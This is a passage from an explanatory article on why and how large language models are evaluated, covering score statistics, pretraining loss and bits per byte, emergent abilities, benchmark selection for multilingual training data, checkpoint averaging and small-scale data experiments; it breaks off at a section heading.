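# Purposes of evaluating large language models: training progress, limitations, risks and human use

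## What a model evaluation is and what it can be for

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To evaluate a model, people run it on chosen tasks, score what it does and use the scores to support a claim or a decision. The most familiar kind of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets people compare results across models and years. Companies usually highlight benchmark scores when they release a new model, and the scores often appear as rankings.

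People test models for several reasons besides ranking them. Developers check whether training is working. Researchers look for tasks a model cannot do, while safety teams and governments look for harmful capabilities. Social scientists study how using a model affects people. A test that suits one of these purposes can mislead someone who uses its score for another.

### How developers train a model

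Models process text as tokens, which range from single characters to whole words and are each assigned a number. Given a sequence of tokens, a model computes a probability for every token that could come next. In training, software compares this prediction with the token that actually came next in a real text, then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers inside it) to make the right token slightly more probable. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, repeats this over trillions of tokens of web pages, academic papers and computer code. This produces a base model, which continues text well but follows instructions unreliably. During pretraining, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which they can test separately.

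Post-training then shapes how the model answers and acts. Developers typically train it on good answers to imitate, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that pass some check.

Few companies publish the details of this process. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published nearly all of them for a family of models built at the Allen Institute for AI, including the data and the intermediate checkpoints. Pretraining their 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised chips, including two short later stages, one on selected material such as mathematics and code and one on long documents. Post-training took about nine more days. Testing took a noticeable part of that time because the team ran each stage several times with different settings and had to choose between the results.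 In the stage that trains on example answers, four parallel runs lasted 36 hours, and evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints took roughly another 12.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the moment of use, and less from making models larger. A single score therefore no longer describes a model, because a base model, its post-trained version and that version with more time to reason can get three different results on the same questions.

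### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose a model correctly answers 70 of the 100 multiple-choice questions on a chemistry test. That score depends on four choices: the model and its settings, the tasks, the scorer, and the method for combining the results into one number.

Testers can easily overlook an evaluation's settings. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), advises testers to record the temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of each token), the reasoning effort and whether the model's safeguards were on. It also recommends recording which company served the model, since the same model can have materially different capabilities depending on the provider.

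*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and distinguished the broader phenomenon a benchmark is meant to measure from the task that represents it and the metric used to score the answers. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. A task can represent its phenomenon poorly. For instance, problems from an exam that forbids calculators contain numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score on them does not predict performance with awkward numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

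The scorer may be a rule, a person or another language model. Exact matching was the most common method, appearing in 81.3% of the benchmarks, against 17.1% for scoring by a language model and 13.0% for human ratings. On a multiple-choice test, the tester can either let the model write an answer or count the option to which it assigns the highest probability as its choice. Open Evals, a team at the AI company Hugging Face, points out in its evaluation guidebook that the second method can overstate the performance of a model that would have written something else if allowed to answer freely.

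The summary number discards a surprising amount of information. Suppose the tester asks two models each chemistry question five times. The first always gets the same 70 questions right and the other 30 wrong, while the second has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt. Both average 70%. But if a question counts as solved when at least one of five attempts succeeds (a measure called pass@k, here with k = 5), the first model still scores 70% and the second scores 99.8%. If all five attempts must succeed, the first still scores 70% and the second scores 17%.

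Real models differ in this way too. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. The models' results on any one question were fairly consistent for word problems about tables, but varied more from one attempt to the next when the task was to judge whether an argument is logically valid.

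### How precise a score is

Had the examiner picked a different 100 chemistry questions, the model might have scored 66 or 73. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions, which allows the use of ordinary sampling statistics. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of the score is

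√( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. For 70% on 100 questions, p(1 − p) is 0.21. Dividing by 100 gives 0.0021, and the square root of that is about 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from about 61% to 79%. Because n sits under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many questions.

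Suppose another model scores 75 on the same test. If we treat the two scores as independent, they differ by 5 points with a standard error of 6.3. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question instead, which removes some of the noise when both models tend to miss the same questions. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the standard error of the difference drops to about 4.5 points, so the second model's lead could still easily be due to chance.

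Even these intervals are somewhat too narrow for a test of this size. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests with known true scores and found that, at 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails at the extremes. It gives a model with 100 right answers out of 100 a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about its score. Among other remedies, they recommend the Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples. It gives about 60% to 78% for the score of 70, and about 96% to 100% for the perfect score. Only 16.0% of the benchmark designers in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

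The standard error measures only the uncertainty that comes from which questions happened to be drawn from the pool. It doesn't account for the pool being the wrong one, or for contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data.

### What people want from a test

*Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 125 papers on testing AI systems and distinguishes three motives for the testing. Comparison means choosing between systems, tracking successive generations, or finding out whether a system can replace or assist a person. Understanding means learning why a system behaves as it does. Assurance means establishing when a system works reliably, or how badly it could behave at worst.

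An explainer by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists three uses for decision-makers: deciding whether to use a model for a particular job, following the trajectory of AI as a whole, and assessing and managing risk. These fit fairly well within comparison and assurance. The model builder's purpose, which Open Evals puts first, fits less well. Someone training a model changes the data or the method, tests the result against an unchanged baseline, and keeps or drops the change. They also test checkpoints during the main run to catch problems. This is a kind of comparison, but it is between versions of one unfinished model, and the results help decide how training continues.

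Burden and colleagues also grouped their papers into six research traditions, or paradigms.

| Paradigm | What its papers do | Usual motive | Usual summary | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Run systems on the same standard tasks | Comparison | Average | 72 (57%) |
| Exploratory | Test a hypothesis about a system's behaviour | Understanding | Average, or reading outputs by hand | 18 (14%) |
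| Construct-oriented | Infer an underlying ability, often with methods from psychology | Understanding | Performance as a function of task features | 15 (12%) |
| Safety evaluations ("Evals") | Search for harmful behaviour and dangerous abilities | Assurance, understanding | Extreme cases, sometimes averages | 13 (10%) |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | Seek guarantees, mostly for systems such as self-driving cars | Assurance | Extreme cases | 10 (7.9%) |
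| Real-world impact | Measure what a system changes when people use it | Comparison | Average | 4 (3.2%) |

These shares are rough because some papers count under two headings, and Burden and colleagues picked works for variety rather than at random. They think benchmarking may be overrepresented. The counts also leave out unpublished tests, which presumably include most of what training teams do every day. Still, the gap between 72 papers and 4 is wide, and they plausibly attribute it to the ethical constraints and logistical problems of experiments with people. They add that these experiments take so long that new models come out before the results are ready.

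### How the purpose changes the design

The International Network's guidance makes choosing a purpose the first step of an evaluation, because the purpose affects which tasks to use, how to score them and what to report.

A buyer choosing between two models for a chemistry help desk can use the test mostly as it is. The buyer cares about typical performance, so an average is the right summary, and both models should answer the same questions and be scored the same way. The buyer's main worries are whether the questions resemble those that customers ask and whether 100 questions are enough to tell two good models apart.

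A training team cares more about how the score changes than about its level. The team will run the test on one checkpoint after another, so the test has to be quick, take little compute, and detect improvement while the model is still poor. The chemistry test has trouble detecting early improvement. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25 on average, with a standard error of 4.3 points. An early checkpoint that scores anywhere from 17 to 33 may therefore have learned no chemistry.

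*How2Everything* (2026), a test built from how-to procedures found on the web, offers an example of a more useful signal. Its scores for six pretraining checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, rise at every step, from 0.09 to 2.61, 4.74, 7.10, 7.66 and 8.39. That steady rise would please a training team, even though a buyer would have no use for a model that scores 8.39 when a later, larger one reaches 43.16. The score of the 1-billion-parameter version slipped from 1.51 to 1.49 between two late checkpoints, but a change that small is no reason to stop a run.

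Suppose a safety team uses the same test to find out whether the model could help someone make a poison. Perhaps ten of the 100 questions are relevant. A model that scores 70 overall could have answered all ten correctly or none of them, so the average is close to useless for this purpose. A model with its safeguards on may also refuse the ten questions, and the scorer will mark each refusal as a wrong answer, making the model seem to know less than it does. To measure ability, the team would switch the safeguards off and work on elicitation, which means getting the best performance the model is capable of. To test the safeguards themselves, the team would switch them back on and search for the rare phrasing that gets past them.

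Burden and colleagues describe a major limitation of safety evaluations, which is that failing to find flaws does not show that a system is safe. If 100 randomly chosen attempts produce no harmful answer, the Wilson interval for the true rate still extends to about 3.7%, and people with bad intentions do not choose their attempts at random.

A researcher who wants to understand the model would ignore the total and look at which 30 questions it missed. NIST analysed the results of 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and found that the chemistry questions were especially hard for the models. The difficulty labels assigned by the question writers were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. To learn what makes a question hard for a model, the researcher would write new questions that differ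 in one respect at a time, such as the number of reasoning steps.

That weak relation should also concern a chemistry teacher, who might assume that a model scoring 70 has at least mastered the easy material. But the teacher mainly needs to know whether pupils learn more chemistry with the model than without it, and the test involved no pupils. A model that scores 95 could leave a class worse off if pupils copy its answers, while one that scores 70 could do some good if its mistakes are easy to spot and its explanations are clear. Finding out requires comparing pupils who use the model with pupils who don't, ideally in a randomised trial, where chance decides which pupils get the model.

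Some evaluators combine designs. In a pilot exercise, NIST (2025) used model testing, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and field testing to evaluate AI systems. It collected judgements from expert annotators and impressions from the people who tried the systems.

### When a claim outruns its test

The buyer, the safety team and the teacher can draw conclusions of very different quality from the same score of 70. Psychologists and educators who design tests for people use the term "validity" for the degree to which evidence supports the claim that someone draws from a test score. Validity depends on the claim as much as on the test. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

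*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) illustrates this with problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Suppose an AI system solves 15 of 20 such problems. One person concludes that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, and another that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The first conclusion is a modest step, because the two kinds of problem use overlapping techniques, and anyone can check it by giving the system the textbook questions. The second goes beyond what the test shows, because reasoning, as the paper describes it, also includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, and twenty competition problems reveal little about these. Supporting it would require evidence that the problems cover the main parts of reasoning, that scores on them agree with other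 measures of reasoning, and that the scores do not merely reflect something else, such as memory.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers based on the same work, reduces the check to three questions: what is the claim, what did the test cover, and do the two match? For the chemistry test, the claim "this model answers about 70% of questions like these" passes easily, but "this model understands chemistry" and "this model will help my pupils" do not.

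Researchers disagree somewhat about whether to focus on improving tests or narrowing the claims based on them. Bean and colleagues, who found that only 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered any evidence of validity, mainly want better tests, with a precise definition of the phenomenon and tasks that represent it fairly. Salaudeen and colleagues agree that better tests would help, but they object to discarding a test that fails to support a broad claim when it may support a narrower one. Their approach is more practical for the hundreds of tests that already exist, because narrowing a claim doesn't require building a new test. It works less well for people who need the broader claim. The European Union's AI Act, for example, refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk and are therefore subject to extra legal duties. A regulator applying it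 needs a conclusion about risk in the world, which a narrow claim about 100 chemistry questions does not provide.

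## Tracking progress during pretraining

During a pretraining run, teams need to know whether the model is still improving and whether anything has gone wrong that would justify stopping the run. They track its loss on the training text, its loss on text kept out of training, and its scores on tasks at successive checkpoints.

### Loss and bits per byte

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so it is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability shrinks. Training software has to compute the loss at every step anyway, so tracking it requires no extra computation, and a problem such as a sudden spike shows up almost immediately. Training loss can also mislead, because developers often repeat their best data and a model can lower its loss on repeated text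 by memorising it. Measuring loss on unseen text helps detect this memorisation.

Losses per token are hard to compare between models, because models cut text into tokens differently. Bits per byte avoids the problem:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(text) / number of bytes in the text

Here P(text) is the probability the model gives to the text, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Take "The cat sat", whose 11 characters, including spaces, take up 11 bytes. Suppose a model splits it into three tokens and gives them probabilities of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/4. The negative base-2 logarithms are 3, 5 and 2, which add up to 10 bits, or about 0.91 bits per byte. If a later checkpoint gives the same tokens probabilities of 1/8, 1/8 and 1/2, the total falls to 7 bits, or about 0.64 bits per byte.

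Now suppose a different model splits the sentence into five tokens but gives the whole sentence the same probability as the first checkpoint did. Its loss per token is 2 bits instead of 3.3, which looks much better, but its bits per byte is still 0.91. Real tokenisers (the programs that split the text) differ even more. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), a paper on building training data for more than 1,000 languages, found that Llama 3's tokeniser splits the average Telugu word into about ten tokens and Gemma's into 3.5. Bits per byte still doesn't make languages comparable, because a Hindi character usually takes three bytes and an English letter takes one.

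### Why accuracy can stay flat while the loss falls

The loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens have little to do with chemistry or arithmetic, so a model can lower its loss for a long time by getting better at grammar and common phrases.

The scoring rule can hide a model's improvement at a task. Suppose the model gives the right answer to a question a probability of 5% and one of the wrong answers 40%. Several checkpoints later, the probabilities are 30% and 35%. The model has improved a lot, but the question scores zero both times because the wrong answer is still more probable.

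Long answers make the effect stronger. If an answer is ten tokens long and every token must be right, a model that gets each token right half the time will get the full answer right about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80% per token it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% about 60%. Steady improvement in per-token accuracy therefore produces a full-answer score that stays near zero for a long time and then rises steeply.

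*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) points out that a lower loss does not guarantee a better score later. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a condition under which lower loss does go with better scores. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that loss corresponds to ability as long as the pretraining data stays the same, even if the model's size, architecture or tokeniser changes. Loss is therefore a good guide while a run continues on one mixture of data, but a weaker one when the team changes the mixture, as the Olmo 3 team did in the last stages of pretraining.

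### The argument over emergent abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which small models lack and which appear suddenly once size or computing power passes some threshold. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning, translation from a few examples and specialised coding tasks among them. The finding mattered because extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted such abilities.

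Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might result from the choice of metric. Under exact matching, an answer to a long sum with one wrong digit scores zero, just as nonsense does. Token edit distance instead measures how many tokens would have to change to correct the answer. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) explains that improvement tends to be smooth and predictable on measures like this.

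Du and colleagues tested this explanation in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They scored intermediate checkpoints on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval, using accuracy, the probability of the correct choice, and the Brier score, which measures the error in the predicted probabilities. The probability and the Brier score change continuously, so they should have improved gradually if emergence were an effect of the metric. But all three measures rose above the level of guessing only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a threshold. Du and colleagues therefore proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that models with a higher pretraining loss lack and models with a lower loss have. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses this definition.

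More recent work has found jumps inside single training runs. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the Pythia models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs per size that started from different random parameters. They gave each checkpoint a short task, such as continuing a repeated string, and checked when the right token became the most probable. Its probability stayed very small and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next, so the jump was not just a product of scoring by accuracy. It came at a different point in each run. Larger models learned the repetition task earlier on average. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned it, while some of the smallest models never did.

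They traced the jump to attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it predicts the next one. When they copied the patterns of 16 components from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the missing performance. The experiments used small models and single prompts, and a benchmark that averages hundreds of questions could combine many such jumps into a more gradual rise. Averaging could also explain how a loss curve can be smooth even when learning is abrupt.

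Van Adrichem and colleagues looked for progress that a flat score can hide. They made each problem easier by showing the model part of a worked solution, or by mixing a stronger model's predictions into its own, and they varied the amount of help. On the GSM8K word problems, models in the Delphi family scored near zero until their training used about 10²² arithmetic operations. When shown a solution with half the words hidden, every model trained with about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations or more scored above 7%. Accuracy rose smoothly with both the amount of help and the amount of training. Using only models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, the researchers could forecast the unaided score of a model trained with 10²³ to within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%. The standard method, which uses only unaided scores, gave a forecast 13 points too low. This help requires worked solutions or a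 stronger model, which a team working on the hardest problems may not have.

Coarse scoring therefore explains some sudden jumps, but not all of them. *Small-Scale Experiments* similarly notes that well-chosen metrics remove some of the irregularity, but that one study found as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale. A team shouldn't take a flat score as proof that the model has stopped learning, or rely on a smooth loss curve to predict when a particular ability will appear.

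### Three ways to pose the same question

Question format also affects how early a test starts to show progress. Suppose the question is which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis, and the options are carbon dioxide, oxygen, nitrogen and helium. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the software computes the probability the model assigns to each option's text as a continuation. In the letter format, the prompt lists the options as A to D, and the software compares the probabilities of the four letters. In the free format, the model writes an answer.

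The cloze format gives a usable reading earliest because it tests what the model practices in pretraining, which is predicting what text is likely to come next. In the letter format, the model also has to connect each letter with its option and predict a letter as the next text, a skill that models pick up only after extensive training. Until then, a model can score about 25% on questions whose answers it has already learned. Free writing is harder still because the model has to produce the answer without any options. Open Evals recommends the cloze format for small early experiments, the letter format once the main run is far enough along, and free writing mainly for post-trained models.

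Cloze scores need a correction for length. "Carbon dioxide" may take more tokens than "oxygen", and each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Testers therefore usually divide each option's log-probability by its number of tokens or characters. Another correction, pointwise mutual information, compares an option's probability with and without the question, which helps when the right answer contains rare words. According to Open Evals, it was often the only measure that rose above chance on difficult exams such as MMLU. On other tests it was the weakest measure on average, and it takes twice as much compute.

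The letter format can even mislead testers about finished models. Hugging Face's *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages* used it to test models specialised in one or a few languages, such as Sarvam-2B for Telugu. These often wrote good answers in their language but scored close to chance on general knowledge. The team offers two explanations. The models may not have trained long enough to handle the format, or they may have seen too little English and other foreign text.

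### How the FineWeb team chose its tests

The same Hugging Face team wanted to build better training data in many languages. It compared different versions of the data by training small models on them, so it needed tests that would work on small models early in training. Many of the existing non-English tests were machine translations of doubtful quality.

The team began with nine languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. It collected 185 tasks and trained 49 models of 1.5 billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens in one language. All the models used the same settings. Some were trained on different web datasets, while others differed only in their random seeds or in which sample of the same data they saw. The team ran the tasks on checkpoints roughly every billion tokens, using the cloze format for multiple-choice questions. The work took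 73,000 GPU hours because the team had to fix and rerun many tasks.

It judged each task by four criteria, which Penedo and colleagues later set out precisely.

| Criterion | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | Spearman correlation between training step and score, averaged over models | At least 0.5 |
| Low noise | Mean score divided by its standard deviation across four repeat runs | At least 20, with free-writing tasks exempt |
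| Above chance | Best final score minus the chance score, divided by the standard deviation near the end of training | At least 3 |
| Stable ordering | Kendall's tau between the rankings of models at consecutive checkpoints | None |

The Spearman correlation compares the order of the checkpoints with the order of their scores:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of checkpoints and d is the difference between a checkpoint's place in time and its place by score. If five checkpoints score 26, 29, 28, 33 and 35, the second and third are each one place out. The sum of d² is 2, and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A single dip does little harm.

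A task can pass the noise criterion even if every model is guessing. If scores are around 25% with a standard deviation of 1 point, the ratio of mean to standard deviation is 25, so the task passes. The third criterion excludes such a task because its best score will barely exceed chance. The signal-to-noise ratio of Heineman and colleagues uses the spread between models as the numerator instead of the mean score.

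Kendall's tau compares how each pair of models is ordered at two checkpoints. Five models form ten pairs, so if one pair swaps places, nine pairs agree and one disagrees, and tau is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. The team ignored the first 15 billion tokens, where the rankings were very unstable, and could not find a reliable threshold for the rest. That gap matters because the purpose was to rank datasets. The Turkish version of Belebele, a reading test, passed the other three criteria but had a tau of only 0.09, so the ranking at one checkpoint barely predicted the ranking at the next. The test can show that a model is learning, but it is poor at showing which of two datasets is better.

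The team kept 96 of the 185 tasks, and the final 2025 version kept 84 of 197. The team also selected for variety, aiming to cover reading, general knowledge, language understanding, common sense and some free writing in each language where possible. The 2025 list includes two tasks below the 0.5 threshold for steady rise, one in Chinese at 0.46 and one in Swahili at 0.44.

Hugging Face's team was surprised to find that a test could be reliable in one language and useless in another, even when the translation method was the same. XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, worked in six of seven languages but failed in Chinese. The team tried four Chinese implementations before finding a reliable one, the only one that native speakers had written.

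### Which tests the LilMoo team dropped

In *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) adapted these criteria for LilMoo, a 0.6-billion-parameter Hindi model they trained from scratch. They ran ten tests on checkpoints about 10 billion tokens apart and recorded when the model first scored 5 points above chance.

| Test | What it asks for | Tokens needed to beat chance by 5 points | Decision |
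|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | The likeliest continuation of a scene | 10 billion | Kept |
| CSQA | A missing name or thing in a sentence | 10 billion | Kept |
| Global PIQA | The practical solution to a physical problem | 10 billion | Kept |
| ARC | Answers to science questions | 168 billion | Kept |
| MMLU | Answers in academic subjects | Never reached | Kept |
| MILU | Knowledge relevant to India | Never reached | Kept |
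| IITP-MR | The sentiment of a film review | 10 billion | Dropped |
| IndicXNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 10 billion | Dropped |
| COPA | The likelier cause or effect | 21 billion | Dropped |
| TruthfulQA | The truthful answer to a question | Never reached | Dropped |

Some tests were rejected even though scores on them rose above chance early. Scores on IITP-MR were above chance at the first checkpoint, but they swung widely and tended to fall as training went on. Scores on IndicXNLI rose early and then levelled off. Scores on COPA and TruthfulQA fluctuated too much to show a trend.

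The decision to keep MMLU and MILU is harder to defend. Neither reached the threshold, and the paper calls MMLU's scores erratic but still lists it among the tests that reliably track improvement. The format may be partly responsible, since the team posed MMLU, MILU and ARC with lettered options. When Penedo and colleagues instead used the cloze format for ARC in Hindi, their best model finished about 23 standard deviations above chance after only 30 billion tokens. Their models were larger and trained on different data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

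Fatimah and colleagues also intended to use the selected tests to compare LilMoo with other models. Keeping the tests on which one's own model improves makes sense for monitoring a training run, but it may bias a comparison with other models.

### Smoothing noisy curves

Even on a well-chosen test, scores can rise and fall erratically during training. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, distinguish two causes. A checkpoint saves the parameters while they are still changing, so it may be unusually good or bad for that stage of training. And when the model writes a single answer to each problem, chance affects which problems it gets right.

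Scores vary between checkpoints partly because the model's parameters keep changing during training. Evaluators can reduce this noise by averaging the parameters of the last few checkpoints and testing the averaged model. Training continues from the latest ordinary checkpoint, so the averaging doesn't affect it. If the random errors in N checkpoints were independent, averaging would divide their variance by N. Scores also vary because the model samples its answers at random. To reduce this noise, evaluators can let the model try each problem several times, such as 16, and score it by pass@k, which estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

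Kendall's tau between the order of the checkpoints and their scores measures how steadily the scores rise. A value of 1 means that every later checkpoint beats every earlier one. The table gives averages over two mathematics tests and two coding tests.

| Model size | Ordinary testing | Averaging five checkpoints | Averaging plus 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.635 | 0.786 | 0.799 |
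| 4 billion parameters | 0.640 | 0.705 | 0.779 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.652 | 0.733 | 0.808 |

For the smallest model, the full method raises the share of checkpoint pairs in the expected order from about 82% to 90%, mostly because of averaging. The benefit varies by test. For the 4-billion-parameter model, tau on the MATH problems fell from 0.663 to 0.617. The measure also depends on the model improving throughout training. If a run goes wrong, averaging over several checkpoints may hide the damage for a while, so a team still needs to watch the loss and the individual checkpoints.

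Repeated attempts are unsuitable for multiple-choice questions because four random guesses at a question with four options include the correct answer 68% of the time. On CMMLU, a Chinese exam, tau fell from 0.910 with one answer per question to 0.304 with four attempts.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether steadier scores help a team pick the right base model. They trained 12 small models in different ways, ranked them, gave them all the same further training on example answers, and ranked them again. When they based the first ranking on one answer per problem, half of the 66 pairs of models changed order, so that ranking predicted the later order of a pair no better than chance. With 16 answers per problem, 15 pairs changed order. The compute needed for testing grows almost in proportion to the number of answers, so a team that tests every checkpoint soon needs much more of it.

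## Choosing a training recipe from small experiments

A developer usually trains a model at full size only once. According to Ettinger and colleagues, training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 would cost about $2.75 million at a rental price of $2 per GPU hour. Few teams could afford to repeat such a run on twenty datasets. Instead, teams train a small model on each candidate dataset, test the small models, and use the dataset that produced the best one for the large run. They choose architectures and training methods in a similar way, but most of the public evidence concerns data.

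This only works if the ranking of the candidate datasets stays the same as models grow. A team can't normally check that, because it trains the large model only on the winning dataset. Even if that model is excellent, a rejected dataset might have produced a better one.

### Decision accuracy

For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained the large models that teams normally skip. They prepared 25 datasets from well-known public collections, including versions without code, versions with stricter quality filters, and mixtures of two collections in different proportions. On each dataset, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds that set the initial parameters and data order. This produced 1,050 models, although the second and third runs stopped early at sizes below 1 billion. The project used about 820,000 GPU hours.

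They measured how well the small models predicted the large ones by decision accuracy:

decision accuracy = pairs of datasets with the same winner at both sizes / all pairs

Suppose small models trained on datasets A, B, C and D score 31, 34, 30 and 36, and large models trained on the same datasets score 52, 55, 54 and 58. Of the six pairs of datasets, only A and C are ranked differently by the small and large models' scores, so decision accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing would give 50% on average. Kendall's tau carries the same information, since it equals twice the decision accuracy minus 1, or 0.67 here.

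The 25 datasets form 300 pairs. Ranking the datasets by the average score of 150-million-parameter models on ten multiple-choice tests correctly identified the better dataset at 1 billion parameters in about 80% of pairs, or about 240. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grew with the square of model size, and a run at 150 million parameters needed only about 2% of the compute of a run at 1 billion. That is good accuracy for so little compute. Decision accuracy, the share of pairs ordered correctly, is also a somewhat harsh measure, because confusing two nearly equal datasets counts as much as confusing the best with the worst.

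Decisions became more accurate with more compute, roughly in line with its logarithm. An unfinished run of a larger model predicted about as well as a finished run of a smaller model that had used the same compute, so a team can stop its test runs early without wasting money. The compute needed depended heavily on the benchmark. ARC Easy, a set of science questions, gave consistent predictions with about 100,000 times less compute than the target run. BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, was useful only when the predictions came from unfinished checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter models themselves.

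### Forecasting scores with a scaling law

Ranking datasets using models of a single size doesn't show how results change with scale. If one dataset gives worse results than another in small models but improves faster with scale and overtakes it, a ranking based on small models will favor the wrong dataset. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to results from models of several sizes and then extend to a larger one, so in principle it can predict this reversal.

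Scaling laws forecast loss very well. The developers of the Delphi models recorded a forecast in advance for their largest run, with 25 billion parameters. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a page describing one of the smaller models, reports that the forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run itself. Forecasting a test score usually takes two steps, from compute to loss and from loss to accuracy:

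L(C) = A / C^α + E

Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here C is the training compute and L is the loss on the correct answers to the test. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The second formula is an S-shaped curve that runs between the score for guessing and the highest achievable score.

Suppose a small model has a loss of 1.00, of which 0.50 is removable, and α is 0.1. With 100 times the compute, the removable part shrinks by a factor of 100^0.1, or 1.58, and the loss falls to about 0.82. With a = 0.75, b = 0.25, k = −10 and L₀ = 0.8, accuracy rises from 34% to 60%. If the first step had put the loss 0.03 too high, the second would have forecast 54%, because small errors in the loss become larger errors in accuracy on the steep part of the curve.

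Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of the scaling-law method, including some with fewer constants and one that predicted accuracy directly from compute. None led to better decisions than ranking the datasets at a single model size with the same compute. Fitting a scaling law requires runs of at least three sizes for each dataset, and that compute could instead train one larger model. They saw the trends for different datasets cross frequently, so a better scaling law might still beat the simple ranking, but they found it hard to tell real crossings from noise.

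An accurate forecast also doesn't guarantee a good choice. A law whose predictions are off by only half a point in random directions will often rank two datasets in the wrong order if they are half a point apart, but a law that predicts every dataset's score 3 points too low still ranks them correctly.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue for dropping the intermediate step because its errors add to those of the next. Their law is

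−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. They fitted it to smaller runs and forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. Over 12 tests the average error was 2.0 percentage points, though on GSM8K it was 5.6, and the direct law extrapolated better than the two-step version. Their models went up to 17 billion parameters but used only two mixtures of data, so the work shows that scores can be forecast at that size without testing whether small models pick the right dataset.

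The relationship between loss and accuracy can be quite regular. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), the researchers plotted accuracy against bits per byte on unseen text for models from 14 million to 600 million parameters. For each task, the models fell on a single curve, whether they had trained on repeated text or on paraphrases of it.

Forecasts become much less reliable when all the small models score near zero, because almost any curve fits those scores. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted an ordinary curve to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models' scores on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The curve predicted nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter version, which actually scored 12%. Their method of giving models partial solutions reduced the error from 88 points to 3. Repeating the small runs also helped. On the Delphi models, using several random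 seeds per size instead of one reduced the average forecasting error from 10.2 points to 3.3.

### Signal and noise

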